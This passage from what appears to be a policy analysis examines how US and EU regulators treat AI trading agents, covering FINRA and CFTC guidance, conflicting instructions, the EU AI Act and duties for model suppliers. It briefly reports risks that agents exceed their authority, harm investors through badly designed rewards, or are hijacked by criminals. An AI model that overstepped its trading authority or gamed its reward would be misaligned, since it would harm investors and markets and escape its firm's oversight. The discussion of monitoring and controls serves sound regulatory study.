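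The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, which the agency had withdrawn in 2025. The proposal concerned firms whose technology steers investors towards what is best for the firm. It would fit a broker's own AI agent better than one the customer brings from outside.

### FINRA's guidance

FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, has discussed agents in more detail than the SEC's rules do. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists trade execution agents among the types FINRA has observed. These agents analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out transactions with varying human oversight. *GenAI*, FINRA's guidance for 2026, warns that agents may exceed their authority, that their reasoning can be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward can lead them to harm investors or markets. Firms may want to store prompts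 and outputs, record the model version used, and decide which actions need human approval.

FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) is advice, and expressly creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. Brokers must still follow the existing rule that requires a reasonable supervisory system for their own business. The guidance is for brokers that use agents themselves and does not mention customers' agents.

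The advice became more specific in December. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's report for 2027 suggests narrow access for agents, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut them down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A trading agent can't work without access to a trading system. If FINRA thinks brokers should be this careful with agents they chose and tested themselves, it is hard to see why a customer's own agent should need less care. The best argument for less care is that customers risk only their own money, but this doesn't cover the people on the other side of the trades or the $30 million rush into a small share.

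The same report describes a notable rise in account takeovers, including cases where criminals used stolen logins to push up small companies' share prices. Brokers look for such thefts partly by checking for unfamiliar devices and odd behaviour, but a criminal who hijacks an agent doesn't need the login.

### The CFTC forum of 28 October 2026

The CFTC held a public forum on AI in Washington on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), one session covered AI's effects on futures and other derivatives markets, and the other covered agents that carry out transactions for market participants. The listed panellists came from companies and from industry and advocacy groups.

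EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that CFTC chairman Michael Selig used the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency rewards and spends them on groceries. He asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what the agent did, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. The current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role. Selig also expected benefits, such as wider access to risk-management tools that only institutions can afford today, but warned that agents built on comparable models might trade alike.

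The agenda included no regulatory decision, and Selig's reported remarks were mostly questions. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* adds that the chairman promised to keep the risks in mind and asked the industry for ideas. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he went further elsewhere, though despite the headline he said only that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

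### Contradictory instructions

Even when duties are clear, the firm and the regulator can give a trading agent instructions that it can't follow at the same time. Suppose a firm's agent holds 5,000 shares of a company whose price is falling fast. The regulator tells all firms to hold no more than 2,000, so the agent has to sell 3,000. The firm's price collar rejects any sale more than 5% below the last trade, and nobody is bidding that high. Both instructions are sensible, but the usual rule for such conflicts, that the stricter one wins, doesn't help because the agent would break the regulator's limit if it kept the 3,000 shares and could sell them only at prices the collar rejects.

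Market makers already face a milder conflict between a duty to trade and a control that stops them. Under EU rules, a firm that has agreed to make a market on an exchange must quote prices for at least half of the trading day, but its own risk limits may require it to stop. The rules therefore list exceptional circumstances that excuse the firm, such as the failure of a data feed that its strategy depends on. The list helps because the exchange and the firm both know it in advance. It was not written for a supplier that withdraws a model during the trading day, or for a model that starts to refuse a kind of trade after an update.

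A supervisor may order a firm to keep everything its agent read and wrote before a suspicious trade, while the supplier's terms call for deleting prompts after 30 days. If the firm hasn't kept its own copy, the evidence can be lost without anyone breaking a rule.

### Relying on somebody else

Additional levels of oversight protect a market less if the people at each level become careless because the others exist. Suppose three independent checks each miss 20% of bad orders, so that together they miss 0.8%. If the teams running them relax and each check misses 50%, together they miss 12.5%, almost sixteen times as many, though no team would think its own lapse was drastic.

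This is an old argument for fewer levels with clearer duties, and it partly supports those who wanted to shrink Regulation AT. But the opposite arrangement has the same weakness when no one is clearly in charge. A customer's agent can go unsupervised because it is reasonable for the broker to rely on the customer to supervise it, for the customer to assume that the AI company tested it, and for the AI company to point out that the broker decides which orders to accept.

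### Who pays and who benefits

A firm deciding whether to buy a new surveillance system will compare the price with its own savings. Suppose the system costs $2 million a year, saves the firm $1 million in expected losses and fines, and saves other traders $5 million. The system is worth having overall, but the firm would lose $1 million a year by buying it. A rule could require the system, or higher fines could make it pay for itself.

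The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. For a rented model, who that is depends on the kind of failure. If 500 firms each spend $100,000 to test the same update, they spend $50 million in total, whereas the supplier might spend $3 million on one thorough set of trading tests and publish the results. Shared tests would give all 500 firms the same blind spots, and each firm would still have to test its own setup because the shared tests would not cover its prompts, tools and limits.

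An oversized order is easiest to stop at the firm, where a line or two of ordinary code is enough. Having the supplier prevent that mistake inside the model would take far more effort and work less well.

### Different rules in different countries

A bank that runs one agent in New York, London, Frankfurt and Mumbai has to satisfy four sets of authorities. British guidance on model risk covers the agent, but American guidance does not. German supervisors expect trade reports to include a code identifying it. In India, the provider of an algorithm that private investors can't inspect has to register it again when its logic changes. An update that takes effect overnight in the other three cities could therefore put such a product on hold in India.

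When rules differ between countries, firms can meet the strictest rule everywhere, which is simple but gives one country influence over trading in the others. They can also run a different version of the system in each country, which multiplies the testing, or move the activity to the most lenient country. Exchanges in different countries trade related products, so moving the activity may move the risk without reducing it.

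A French supervisor can inspect and fine a trading firm in Paris, but trading law gives it no comparable power over the California AI company that supplies the firm's model. The EU has tried to regulate such suppliers through a different law.

### Does the EU AI Act reach trading?

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In finance, its list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, but not trading systems. A bank could therefore face more duties under the Act for a program that decides on a $5,000 loan than for an agent that trades $5 billion of shares.

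The difference arises because the law's high-risk list is meant to address harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a distorted share price doesn't fit that description very well. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas already on it and for harms of that kind. Adding trading to the list would probably take new legislation.

The Act does affect many trading agents indirectly. Since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the makers are based, to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Makers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties can help a trading firm understand a model it gets from a supplier, but they are not specific to markets, and self-matching a few lots of shares would be unlikely to count as a serious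 incident.

*AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) compares the AI Act's high-risk duties with MiFID II, the EU law behind the algorithmic trading rules, and finds the AI Act potentially superior. MiFID II regulates the firm that uses an algorithm, while the high-risk rules are more prescriptive and mainly regulate the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, document the design, build in automatic logs, and make human oversight possible.

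Some of these duties closely match known gaps. Ren and colleagues found no published study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision, and a legal duty to build in logs would address that gap. A duty to manage risk during design could make the reward reviews that Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a legal requirement.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the extra duties would improve oversight. Many trading firms build their own systems, so the provider and the user would be the same company, and the duties would add no independent party. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider certifies its own compliance. The Act also allows a system that keeps learning to change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes beforehand. This is practical for an agent that retrains every night, but the original assessment may miss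 changes that nobody planned.

Azzutti proposes repeating the Act's risk tiers within algorithmic trading, so that duties depend on the system, rather than simply adding trading to the list. A model that forecasts volume might then need only basic documentation, while a reinforcement-learning market maker that runs with little supervision would face roughly the full set of duties. Azzutti also admits that the concrete threats from AI trading are still poorly understood, which would make it hard to set the boundaries between tiers.

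### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

FINRA and the industry body FMSB think existing rules can handle AI. In their view, a firm has to supervise its business, stop erroneous orders and avoid manipulation, whatever tool it uses. FINRA says its rules apply "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". Specific rules also become outdated. If Regulation AT had passed, US futures firms might now be archiving source code that explains very little about their agents.

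That is a strong argument for the duties themselves, and order checks support it, because a price collar works on any order. The weakness is in how firms show they have met those duties. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the present regimes: the logic of a decision is written down, the system's state is the firm's book, which the firm reconciles every day, and an approved version behaves the same way until someone deliberately changes it. Language-model agents break all three assumptions. A firm can still have a duty to know what its agent is doing, but it can no longer rely on the usual evidence to show that it knows.

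This position is harder to defend for customers' agents. Neutral rules could in principle cover them, since FINRA could interpret the duty to supervise as including any connection that a broker opens to outside agents. But someone would have to announce that interpretation, and FINRA has so far avoided making new ones in its published material.

### New powers and live data

Kurshan and colleagues want firms to send regulators telemetry continuously, and regulators to issue updates that firms' systems must enforce. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has, more cautiously, raised the idea of market-wide guardrails. They reason that agents at many firms can together cause harm within minutes, that no firm can detect it from its own records, and that a regulator whose data is five days old can only explain it afterwards.

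Live data could mean order records or records from inside the AI agents. Live order records would let a regulator connect activity on several exchanges while there is still time to act. Exchanges already collect these records in real time, so the obstacles are money and organisation. Live records from inside the agents would be much harder to use. Ren and colleagues point out that the common technical standard for logging AI agents has no field for when an input became available or for the intent behind an order. Regulators who collected such logs from 300 firms today couldn't properly compare them.

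The dispute over secrecy would also return, and it would be worse because an agent's prompts and memory may describe a strategy in plain English, which makes them easier to steal and exploit than code. Methods for pooling confidential figures can protect totals, but not the detailed logs that an investigator needs.

Live monitoring has a further drawback that its supporters rarely discuss. A regulator that watches an agent misbehave and does nothing will share the blame, so it will be tempted to intervene often. Firms may then treat the absence of an intervention as approval. Regulators could avoid most of these problems if they instead had the power to demand particular logs within hours of an alert, though they would act somewhat later.

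### Duties for model suppliers

Azzutti's comparison supports putting duties on developers of trading systems, and the lawmakers ask in their letter whether AI developers can be held accountable. A supplier can fix a fault once for every customer. It also knows about updates before anyone else, and firms can get much of the information listed in the table of rented models only from the supplier.

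Suppliers of general-purpose models can say that they don't know what a customer will do with the model. The firm writes the prompt, sets the goal, chooses the tools and decides how much money is at stake. In ReguSim, GPT-6 Astra had far more orders rejected when the prompt gave it an aggressive personality, and it would be strange to hold OpenAI responsible for that part of the prompt. If suppliers had to pay for customers' trading losses, many would ban trading in their terms. Some firms would then switch to models they can download and run themselves, and would have no supplier to ask for help.

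Duties could also slow new releases. John Lothian News reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, urged the CFTC to encourage the government to let AI laboratories release their newest models as soon as possible. He argued that this reduces both market risk and hacking risk. DRW would presumably benefit from having those models early. For a firm that has to retest its agents after each release, a faster schedule means more work and probably more untested versions in use.

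Narrower duties would avoid most of these objections. Suppliers could be required to keep a fixed version available for a stated period, give notice before changing it, and pass on reports of serious faults to their financial customers. They would not need to know any customer's strategy, and trading firms would stay responsible for their own trades. If one customer's agent began to trade with itself after an update on Monday, a report from the supplier could let other customers retest their agents before the market opened on Tuesday.
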